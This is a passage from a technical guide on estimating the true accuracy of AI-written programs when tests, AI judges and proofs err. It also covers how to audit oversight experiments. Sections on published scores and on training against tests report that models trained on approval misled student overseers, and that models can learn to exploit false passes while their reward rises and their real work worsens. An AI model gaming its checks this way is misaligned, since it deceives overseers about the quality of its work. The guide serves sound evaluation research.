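Both arms need to be audited. An experimenter who audited only the arm where Ben worked without the critic would find his score six points too high. Subtracting six points from both arms would give 86% without the critic and 80% with it, so the critic would still look harmful. The assisted score should instead be raised by six points.

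Simulations of medical tests in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed the same pattern. An imperfect reference usually caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests, but the bias was strong when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Odds ratios between the tests were more biased, even when the errors were uncorrelated, so the plain difference is a safer measure.

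Correcting each prompt's score separately requires large audits. In Crayton's study of prompts, this method gave an interval about 34 points wide for the difference between the two scores. The automatic scorer's estimated false-alarm rate was 4% for one prompt and 18% for the other, but both estimates came from small audits. Crayton calculates that detecting a ten-point difference between such rates would take about 292 acceptable responses per arm.

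When overseers judge the same programs with and without assistance, measuring the difference in accuracy takes less expert review. If the two verdicts on a program agree, they are both right or both wrong, so that program can't affect the difference. Experts therefore need to review only the programs on which the verdicts differ, or a random sample of them. Ben's verdicts differ on 60 of 1,000 programs. All 60 programs are wrong, and only his assisted verdicts reject them, so the critic improved his accuracy by 60/1,000, or six percentage points.

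This avoids the bias of discrepant resolution because the experimenter chooses programs on which the arms disagree, regardless of the test results. It gives the difference in accuracy between the arms but not the accuracy of either one.

The shortcut does not work when overseers repair programs, because each arm then produces different repairs. In Wen and colleagues' repair experiment, assistance raised the non-experts' pass rate from 30% to 63% and the experts' rate by the same amount, to 90%. If the tests accept 25% of wrong repairs in both arms and reject no correct ones, the non-experts' true gain is 44 points rather than 33. But assistance may also change the mistakes that remain. If the tests accept 10% of wrong unassisted repairs and 40% of wrong assisted ones, perhaps because the assisted ones are closer to correct, the gain is only 17 points. The benefit is large in both cases, but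 its size depends on false-pass rates that could differ between the arms.

### Reading published scores

Test errors probably don't explain the main result of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which students judged a model's programs. The students approved 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained on simulated approval and 47.9% after. The researchers calculated these rates on problems where the programs from both before and after training had failed the tests, so false passes can't affect them. However, a student who rightly approved a program that the tests wrongly rejected would count as misled.

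The rise in the students' overall error rate is less certain because that rate includes programs that passed the benchmark's tests. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark averaged 34. A wrong program that passes all the benchmark's tests will usually pass a few simple ones too, so the students probably approved most of these programs and were scored as correct. If so, the measured error rates before and after training are both too low.

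Training may also have increased the number of false passes, because it rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which are part of the reference. If more of the trained model's wrong programs passed the whole suite, the students' error rate rose by more than the reported 14 points.

Scores are hardest to interpret when the overseer sees the reference's verdict. Guo and colleagues showed AI reviewers the official SWE-bench test results for 122 coding-agent runs, then scored the reviewers against those same tests. Two of the six reviewers matched the tests on every run. They present this as an upper bound on what a weak reviewer could do with a reliable check. The result shows that some reviewers can follow clear evidence, but not whether the tests were right. Of the 122 runs, 32 had passed the tests. If about 20% of those patches were wrong, as in SWE-ABS, both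 reviewers approved about six wrong patches, and a reviewer that judged every patch correctly would have scored only 95%.

False passes explain little of why the reviewers did poorly when they didn't have the test results. GPT-4.1, working from an organised but unchecked summary of each run, rejected 62% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 20 of 32. Even if six of the 32 were wrong and it rejected all six, it also rejected about 14 of the 26 correct ones.

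## Combine several imperfect references when no expert labels exist

All the corrections so far need expert verdicts, either on a sample of the results or on earlier work that reveals a and b. An experimenter without them can still compare several imperfect references with one another. If two test suites and an AI reviewer agree about whether a program is correct, the most likely reason is that their shared verdict is right.

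Latent class analysis uses this idea to estimate the true rate θ and the a and b of each reference. It assumes that every program belongs to one of two unobserved (hence "latent") classes, correct or wrong. The estimates are the values that best explain how often the references agree and disagree.

### Count the unknowns

Two references can accept a program together, reject it together, or disagree in two ways. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns (θ, plus an a and a b for each reference), so many combinations fit the data equally well. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes this problem for criminal trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict but nobody knows whether the defendants were guilty.

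One solution is to add a third reference. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains that three references give eight combinations of verdicts and so seven free frequencies, matching the seven unknowns. Another solution, which Hui and Walter found in 1980, is to apply the same two references to two populations with different true rates. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own true rate.

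| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Two references, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three references, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two references, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Two test suites that never reject correct work | 3 | 3 |
| Tests with a = 1 and proofs with b = 0 | 3 | 2 |

In designs with enough frequencies, the estimates also depend on the assumption of conditional independence. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three medical tests and finds that they "have no basis" when that assumption fails.

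### Two references and two populations

Suppose the tests from the running example and Ana, the overseer from the previous section, judge two batches of 1,000 programs that no expert has seen.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 700 | 325 |
| Ana accepts | 620 | 270 |
| Both accept | 560 | 135 |

If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.70 × 0.62 = 43.4% of the first batch. Both accept 56.0%, an excess of 0.126. The excess for the second batch is 0.047. Under conditional independence, the excess equals θ(1 − θ)(a − b)(u − v), where u and v are Ana's acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs.

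The tests' pass rate differs by 0.375 between the batches, which equals (a − b)(θ₁ − θ₂). Ana's differs by 0.35, which equals (u − v)(θ₁ − θ₂). Dividing each excess by the product of these two differences cancels the error rates and leaves only the true rates:

θ₁(1 − θ₁) = 0.96(θ₁ − θ₂)²

θ₂(1 − θ₂) = 0.36(θ₁ − θ₂)².

One solution is θ₁ = 0.60 and θ₂ = 0.10, which gives a = 1 and b = 0.25 for the tests and u = 0.90 and v = 0.20 for Ana. These are the true values, obtained without an expert reading any of the programs.

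The equations have a second solution, θ₁ = 0.40 and θ₂ = 0.90, in which the labels "correct" and "wrong" are swapped. The tests would then accept every wrong program and a quarter of the correct ones. The verdicts alone can't rule this out. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) resolves it by assuming that at least one chosen judge accepts correct work more often than wrong work, which is a safe assumption for most test suites.

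A more serious difficulty is that the error rates must be the same in both populations. A strong model and a weak model are useful as the two populations because their true rates differ so much, but b can differ too. In SWE-ABS, it was 44% for the top agent and 8% for GPT-4o. Suppose the tests accept only 10% of the wrong programs in the second batch instead of 25%. The tests then accept 190 of that batch, and both accept 108. The same calculation gives a true rate of 0.67 for the first batch instead of 0.60, and puts Ana's acceptance rate for correct programs at 83% instead of 90%. The estimates all look reasonable and reproduce the observed frequencies exactly.

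The method also needs the true rates in the two populations to be far apart. If the rates were 60% and 55%, Ana's pass rates would differ by 3.5 points, less than the sampling error for batches of this size. Spencer describes an application to 411 burglary and car-theft trials, with the two crimes as the two populations. The estimated probability that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

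### Estimate the number of wrong programs from two test suites

If two test suites never reject correct work, both have a = 1. That leaves three unknowns (θ and the two false-pass rates), so one population is enough to estimate them.

Biologists use the same calculation to count animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If most of the second group have tags, the first catch must have included most of the population. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of faults in a program.

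Suppose two people separately write test suites for the 1,000 programs. The first suite rejects 300 programs and the second rejects 240, including 180 that the first also rejects. The first suite therefore caught 180 of the 240, or 75%, of the wrong programs that the second suite found. If it also caught 75% of all the wrong programs, their number is 300/0.75, or

300 × 240 / 180 = 400.

The two suites together rejected 360 programs, so about 40 of the estimated 400 wrong programs pass both. The estimate of θ is 0.60, and the estimated false-pass rates are 25% for the first suite and 40% for the second. The sampling error on the estimate of 400 wrong programs is only about 18 either way.

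The error can be much larger if both suites tend to miss the same bugs, because they then also tend to catch the same ones. Suppose 220 programs fail both suites instead of 180. The estimate falls to 300 × 240 / 220 = 327, although 400 programs are still wrong. It implies that only 7 wrong programs pass both suites, when 80 do.

This can happen even if the suites' authors share nothing. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example with two lists of people from two regions. Within each region, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, but the lists are still related overall if both cover one region better than the other. A mix of easy and hard bugs has the same effect. If, as in the earlier example, half of 400 wrong programs fail on one input in ten and the other half on one in a thousand, two independent suites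 of ten random tests would each reject about 132 programs, with about 85 rejected by both. The method would then estimate about 206 wrong programs in total, missing nearly all of those with rare bugs.

An experimenter can check how much the answer depends on independence. The number of wrong programs that pass both suites is

k × (rejected only by the first) × (rejected only by the second) / (rejected by both),

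where k is the odds ratio, which is 1 when the suites' errors are independent. With 120, 60 and 180 programs in the three groups, k = 1 gives 40. If k is 2, then 80 wrong programs pass both suites and the total is 440. If k is 3, the total is 480. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for counts of people, where lists usually overlap too much and the estimates are too low.

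With more than two suites, an experimenter can allow for some bugs being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies models that do this to bug reports from crowds of testers. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs. Seven of these appear only once, which suggests that many more remain unseen, and the model predicts 24 bugs in total.

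Capture–recapture doesn't give a useful estimate if the second suite merely extends the first, as the enlarged suites in EvalPlus do. Suppose an extended suite rejects 360 programs, including all 300 that the original suite rejects. The formula gives 300 × 360 / 300 = 360, which is the number the extended suite rejects. Using only the added tests as the second suite doesn't help if their author designed them to catch what the first suite missed, because the overlap would then be unusually small and the estimate could be far too high.

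False rejections also raise the estimate. If the second suite rejected 30 correct programs that the first accepted, it would reject 270 in all, and the formula would give 450.

### Bracket the true rate with tests and proofs

Tests and proofs err in opposite directions, so together they can bound the true rate θ, but they may not determine it exactly. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 programs have a proof that they meet their full requirement, and 300 others fail a test. If the proofs never certify a wrong program and the tests never reject a correct one, at least 350 programs are correct and at least 300 are wrong, so θ is between 0.35 and 0.70.

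Assuming conditional independence can't narrow this range. Capture–recapture works because two test suites make the same kind of error, so their overlap is informative. Here the prover fails only on correct programs and the tests fail only on wrong ones, so their errors never fall on the same program. The data fit perfectly whether the 350 programs that pass the tests but have no proof are all correct, which would mean the prover succeeds on half of the correct programs, or all wrong, which would mean the tests accept 54% of wrong programs.

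Experts need to sample only the 350 programs that the bracket leaves undecided. Reviewing 100 of these would give a margin of about 0.03 on θ, compared with about 0.05 for 100 reviews spread over all 700 passes.

If a program has a proof but fails a test, at least one of the assumptions is false. The test may be too strict, the formal statement may be too weak, or the proof may cover a different version of the code. An experimenter should find the cause of every such conflict before using the bracket. The absence of conflicts is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because a formal statement can omit the same case that the tests omit.

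### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With many references, nobody solves the equations by hand. Dawid and Skene published an algorithm in 1979 that estimates the error rates of several observers and the true answers at the same time. For programs, it works like this:

1. Guess how likely each program is to be correct, for example from the share of references that accept it.
2. Use those probabilities to calculate θ and each reference's a and b. A program with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct program and 0.2 of a wrong one.
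3. Use the new θ, a and b to recalculate the probability for each program.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives θ = 0.60. One reference has a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, and two others are much less accurate, with a = 0.70 and b = 0.40. The first accepts a program and the other two reject it. A correct program would get these verdicts with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855, and a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018. Weighting these by 0.60 and 0.40 gives an 88% chance that the program is correct, even though two of the three references rejected it.

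The multiplication in step 3 assumes conditional independence. If the two weaker references were copies of each other, the algorithm would count the same evidence twice.

### Reduce open-ended answers to classes

The algorithm needs verdicts from a short list, such as accept and reject. Programs can return any number or text, so an experimenter has to group the programs before comparing their answers. One way is to run them on the same inputs and put those that always return the same outputs in one class.

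*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the Dawid–Skene algorithm to choose a reference solution for a programming problem when no trusted solution existed. For each problem, a model wrote ten simple, slow programs, and the researchers ran them on 300 random inputs. They treated the programs as observers and the inputs as items, and recorded only whether each program's output on an input matched the most common one. The algorithm then estimated, for each input, whether the programs that matched or those that didn't were more likely to be right.

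To illustrate the advantage over voting, they use a coupon that is valid for a purchase of at least $25 and at least three items. Three programs implement the rule correctly, two require more than $25, and two require more than three items. On a purchase of exactly $25 with exactly three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones. But on other inputs the two kinds of faulty program give different results, so the algorithm can give the correct programs higher reliability scores.

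Grouping loses information in three ways:

- *Different wrong answers look the same.* Suppose four programs return 7 and the other six each return a different number. The answer 7 is probably right, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. A label of "matches" or "doesn't match" records a split of four against six, just as it would if the six had all returned 3.
- *Programs that differ only on untested inputs end up in one class.* A program with a rare bug can therefore look identical to a correct one.
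- *Correct programs can end up in different classes.* This happens when a task allows several valid outputs, such as a list in any order.

A simpler measure, which Dong and colleagues call "incoherence", doesn't require estimating each program's reliability. It is the chance that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on the same input. If there is only one right output, at least one of the two programs is wrong whenever their outputs differ, so the average error rate on that input is at least half the disagreement rate. If pairs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%. It could be much higher, because programs that all make the same mistake give the same output.

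### How well it worked on generated programs

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 182 contest problems. It adopted the highest-scoring program only if its estimated reliability was at least 0.95. When GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the programs, 87–89% of the adopted programs were correct, compared with 50% for the much weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B. A program counted as correct if it gave no wrong answer on the benchmark's hidden tests, so false passes could make these figures too high.

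With DeepSeek-V3.2, the algorithm adopted a correct program for 69% of the problems where one was available, compared with 60% for simple voting, at about the same precision. The gain is useful, but more than one in ten of the reference solutions would still be wrong. Tests based on the wrong ones would reject correct programs, as the faulty reference solutions in HumanEval would have done.

The researchers also checked whether shared mistakes undermined the method. They grouped the wrong programs for each problem by their outputs, taking fewer groups as a sign of more shared mistakes. The method adopted a wrong program 10.2% of the time when all the wrong programs fell into one group, and 10.0% when they fell into five or more.

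This is less reassuring than it seems. When all the wrong programs behaved alike, there were on average only 1.9 of them among the ten candidates, so the correct programs usually outnumbered them. When the wrong programs fell into five or more groups by behavior, there were 7.8 on average. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when most of the programs share one mistake. It also leaves out problems where every program was wrong, and there a shared mistake would earn a high reliability score.

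### When agreement doesn't mean correctness

Latent class analysis finds the two classes that best explain the agreement between references, and these may not be "correct" and "wrong". Spencer gives an example from a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a poor grade. University records showed that about a quarter of those who had received a D or F failed to report it on the first question, and about a quarter on the third. Latent class analysis estimated these shares at only 2.1% and 1.2%. People who forget or hide a bad grade tend to do so each time, so the analysis classified many of them as never having received one.

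In another of Spencer's examples, 666 people took three hearing tests. Judged against a definitive test, the first hearing test gave false alarms for 40.1% of people with normal hearing, but latent class analysis estimated this rate at 12.9%. The analysis also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, compared with 42% by the definitive test. Spencer shows that, under widely applicable conditions, the method makes references look more accurate than they are.

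The same thing could happen if one model wrote two test suites and also reviewed the programs, since all three references could share the model's misreadings. Adding an independent human reviewer might not help, because the analysis could count the human's disagreements with the other references as mistakes.

Checking how well the estimates fit the data often fails to reveal the problem. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The standard checks identified the related pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 50–65% of the time. The estimated detection rates of the related tests were typically about 9 percentage points too high, and sometimes 40.

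An experimenter can add terms for related errors to the analysis, but each term is another unknown. Three references in one population leave no room for these terms. Four references give 15 free frequencies for 9 basic unknowns, which leaves room for six terms out of a possible 12 (six pairs of references, each with one term for correct work and one for wrong work). *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that with few tests, the data may not distinguish between different assumptions about related errors, even when those assumptions lead to different estimates of the error rates.

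More recent methods still depend on knowing which references are related. In simulations from *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), a model with the right relationships did much better than one that assumed independence. When the model had to find the relationships itself, it often failed to settle on an answer if they were complicated. An experimenter should therefore decide in advance which references are likely to share mistakes, based on who wrote them and what information they used.

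### Use a few expert labels as anchors

Even a few expert verdicts can make these methods much more reliable. The verdicts show which class is the correct one, which solves the problem of swapped labels, and they reveal cases where all the references agree but are wrong.

Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated studies of a parasitic disease with five imperfect tests and 250 people, 8% of whom were infected. When the tests' errors were related and nobody had a definitive diagnosis, the estimated infection rate was 12% in one simulated study and 37% in another. Definitive diagnoses for a random 20% of people greatly improved the estimates, though some detection rates could still be off by 10 points. Lacking definitive diagnoses harmed the estimates more than choosing the wrong model did. A National Institutes of Health summary of later work by Albert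 and Dodd reports that definitive results for a small percentage of cases make the estimates insensitive to assumptions about related errors.

Unlabelled work can also make estimates from a few labels more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones to evaluate several classifiers. The accuracy estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the true values on average, and the error was 5.6 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone. With 100 labels, the error was only 1.6 times smaller than with the labels alone. The method uses each classifier's confidence as well as its verdict, so an experimenter who has only passes and failures should expect a smaller benefit.

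Experts must label some of the work that every reference accepts, because false passes shared by all the references appear only there. In the capture–recapture example with shared blind spots, 680 programs pass both test suites. The formula implies that about 1% of them are wrong, but the true share is about 12%. An expert who checked a random 100 of them would probably find about 12 wrong programs, rather than the one implied by the formula.

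## Check whether the error rates hold for new models and repeated attempts

The rates a and b describe how a reference performs on one collection of work. The same tests can have a different b when a new model writes the programs, when the tasks get harder, or when a model keeps writing programs until one passes.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

In SWE-ABS, b was far higher for the top agent than for the older GPT-4o. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same pattern on short HumanEval tasks, with the enlarged EvalPlus suite as the reference. Across 17 models, b on the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by b gave almost the same order as ranking by ability.

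Iyengar presents this as a replication of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), but that paper measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Both findings can be true. Suppose 10% of the weak model's programs are correct and 85% of the strong model's are. With the values of b above, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, although the tests accept a far larger share of the strong model's wrong programs.

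Model judges have the same difficulty. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. When a stronger model had written the answers, the judges caught far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones.

If a judge gives a score, its pass mark can be adjusted for each model it checks. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the large model's wrong answers more often. This adjustment requires known-correct answers from each model, and it can't be made to a test suite, which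 has no pass mark.

### Easy and hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues also found that judges recognised correct answers less often on hard problems, so a was lower there. Difficulty had no consistent effect on b. But in Iyengar's data on SWE-bench patches, a model judge was more lenient on easy issues.

Suppose half of the 1,000 programs in the running example are for easy tasks and half for hard ones:

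| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong programs that pass | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 450 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Hard tasks | 150 | 350 | 70 | 0.20 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |

If the same model now attempts 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, 84% of its programs will be correct and 90.8% will pass. Correcting with the overall b of 0.25 gives 88%, four points too high. Correcting the easy and hard tasks separately, then weighting them by their new shares, gives 84%.

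Averaging over difficulty can also mislead an experimenter deciding how to use a judge. Iyengar looked at the benefit of taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of using one, on graduate-level science questions with 64 attempts each. Average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, but the real gain was 4.8. A prediction that kept the differences between questions gave 4.6.

### When a model tries until the tests pass

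Let q be the model's chance of writing a correct program on one attempt at a task, and suppose the tests accept every correct program. Each attempt then has three possible results. With probability q the program is correct and passes, with probability (1 − q)b it is wrong and passes, and otherwise it fails and the model tries again. The chance that the program that finally passes is correct is therefore

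q / (q + (1 − q)b).

With b = 0.25, this is 86% for a task with q = 0.6 and 17% for one with q = 0.05. If the tests also reject some correct programs, aq replaces q in both places, which lowers the result further.

For any one task, this chance is the same on the first attempt as on the hundredth. The passes still get worse as attempts go on, because the easy tasks pass early and leave mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval: 58% of tasks are easy, with q = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with q = 0.13. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, those values give:

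| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing program | Tasks with a correct passing program | Wrong share of passes on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 42% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 62% |
| 10 | 99% | 71% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 72% | – |

After ten attempts, the usual correction greatly overestimates the share of tasks with a correct program. The pass rate is 99.4%, and correcting it with b = 0.25 gives 99.2%, but only 71% of tasks have a correct program. The tests still accept 25% of wrong programs on each attempt, but after ten attempts, 98% of the tasks without a correct program have a wrong one that passed. The correction therefore needs b = 0.98.

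Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task with each model on HumanEval. They accepted programs using the original tests and judged correctness using the enlarged suite. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this analysis. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

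Iyengar later tested the idea over many more attempts. If s = aq + (1 − q)b is the chance that one attempt passes, the chance of ending with a correct program within N attempts is

(aq/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so aq/s is a ceiling. Iyengar estimated the error rates and the spread of difficulty from 8 to 64 labelled attempts per programming-contest task, then predicted the results for up to 8,192 attempts. The predictions were off by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for a curve fitted to the early results. The improvement is modest partly because the tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks and many on a few. Retrying is therefore risky mainly on those few tasks. The formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which is false if a model keeps writing the same wrong program.

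Proofs are safer to retry. If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel is sound, b = 0, so an accepted proof is correct no matter how many attempts came before it. An unfaithful statement affects every attempt equally, and more attempts only raise the chance that the prover proves the wrong theorem.

Retrying is much riskier when the model can rewrite the formal statement, as Zhang and colleagues' translation agent could. Their model judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Repeated revision may explain only part of this drop, because longer runs probably involved harder statements and runs stopped at 24 steps even if nothing had compiled. A long run is still a useful warning that the formal statement may be wrong.

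### Training against the tests

When developers reward a model for passing tests, an incorrect program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training can make both more common. Suppose that before training, the model in the running example writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct and another 100 are incorrect but pass. After training, 700 are correct and 150 are incorrect but pass. The pass rate rises from 70% to 85%, while the share of correct programs rises from 60% to 70%.

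The old correction overstates the gain even more than the raw pass rate does. The tests now accept 150 of 300 wrong programs, so b has doubled to 0.50. Correcting the 85% pass rate with the old b of 0.25 gives 80%, an apparent gain of 20 points. The true gain is 10 points, and the raw pass rate showed a gain of 15.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with unreliable checks. Random errors mostly slowed learning. They shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong work to a − b, where a is the share of correct work that passes and b is the share of wrong work that passes, but correct work still earns more as long as a is greater than b. False passes that a model can learn to produce are more dangerous, because they can stall training or ruin the model even if they are rare at first. If a model learns to exploit them, its reward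 can keep rising while its work gets worse.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how well training tolerates random errors in test results. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. For each group of 16 attempts at a problem, they reversed all the test results with a chosen probability. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

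Compared with training on true results, reversing 5–20% of groups lowered the model's best score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. The drop was eight points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training worked this well partly because of how the researchers added the errors. The model learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so reversing the results for a whole group of attempts reverses the comparison. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% outweigh them. Reversing individual results instead scrambles the comparison within a group. When the researchers did this to 10% of attempts, the best score was 86.4%, against 89.1% for reversing 10% of groups.

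Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up. A real test suite misses the same bug every time, so a model can learn to exploit the gap. They also tried replacing the tests with a judge, a model that predicted the test results and could make the same errors repeatedly. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% using the true results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 70.4%, and the reward from the judge kept rising while the true score fell. This doesn't prove that the trained model was exploiting the judge, because each judge was used in only one training run and the reward and true score were measured on different problems.

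Training can work even when the score is inaccurate. With 20% of results reversed, a model whose programs truly pass 89% of tests would appear to pass only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.89 = 73%. Training in that experiment lost less than a point, but a score taken from the same noisy results would be 16 points too low. The score can also be too high. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. A successful training run is therefore no evidence that a and b are still right.

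### When an unchanged judge marks a better model

A judge can become misleading even if its a and b stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge Lean translations of 227 statements by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of those it had written itself without tools. Another 11.0% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 12.8% of Opus 5.5's compiled but were rejected by the judge. Only 4 of these 54 rejected translations had translation errors, as the section on audits described.

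The AI reviewers attributed 32 of the other 50 to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or the other. Some evidence against the judge doesn't depend on the reviewers. GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that were proved equivalent in Lean. In one case the judge gave essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2.

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a model's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If 1% are unfaithful, only 8% of the rejections are correct. At these error rates, most rejections are mistakes once fewer than 10% of the model's statements are unfaithful.

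The correction formula still works here if a and b really are 0.90 and 0.10. The checker would accept 89.2% of the better model's work, which the formula corrects to 99%. But because nearly all the work is correct, a small error in a would now change the result substantially. If a were really 0.95, the corrected rate would be 93% instead of 99%. Zhang and colleagues did not review the later models' accepted translations, so their overall error rates remain unknown.

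### Reusing an audit for another model

If an experimenter reuses a and b for a model they don't fit, the resulting error grows as a − b shrinks. In one of Fiedler's simulations, a − b was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for another. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference between the models than leaving the scores uncorrected.

A shared correction can be wrong even when the two models' values of a − b look similar. On mathematics questions, Fiedler compared the same Gemma and Qwen models whose biology results were badly wrong. Their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The interval for the difference in a − b included zero, so sharing one audit seemed defensible. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6. Prediction-powered inference with a separate audit for each model put it 0.9 points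 behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

An interval that includes zero may only mean that the audits were too small to detect a difference. The check also requires labelled work from both models, so sharing an audit saves less labelling. Fiedler suggests sharing an audit only after establishing that the rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models.

### When to measure the error rates again

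An experimenter can use a small audit to test the old rates before paying for a large one:

1. Record what the old rates describe, including the model version, the tasks, the version of the tests, the number of attempts allowed and the rule for choosing the final answer.
2. Divide the tasks by difficulty before looking at the new results, for example by how often several earlier models passed them. Zhou and colleagues found similar trends whether or not they used known answers to estimate difficulty.
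3. Use the old a and b to predict how many errors a random sample of the new model's passes and rejections should contain.
4. Have experts review that sample, and compare the errors they find with the prediction. If the model had several attempts, they should review the answers it finally submitted and note how many attempts each one took.

In the training example, if b were still 0.25, the new pass rate of 85% would mean that 50 of the 850 passes, or 6%, were wrong. A random sample of 50 passes would then contain about three wrong programs on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. The true share is 18%, so the experts would probably find about nine. Fifty reviews would usually be enough to show that the old rate no longer holds, but not to measure the new one precisely.

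The experimenter should run a full audit if a count is surprising or a corrected rate is below 0 or above 1. The experimenter should also repeat the small audit whenever the model has had more training, the tests or the task mix have changed, or the model gets more attempts. An old audit can't replace the new one, even if the old one was larger. When Iyengar used small samples of the oldest systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard to forecast how many issues later systems would solve, every method's forecasts were far too low.

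Small audits can't give precise error rates for every level of difficulty. Experts who have time for only a few extra reviews should prioritize hard tasks and passes that took many attempts, then weight the results to account for the uneven sampling. The experimenter should also report the first-attempt pass rate, because a value of b measured on single attempts can correct only that rate.
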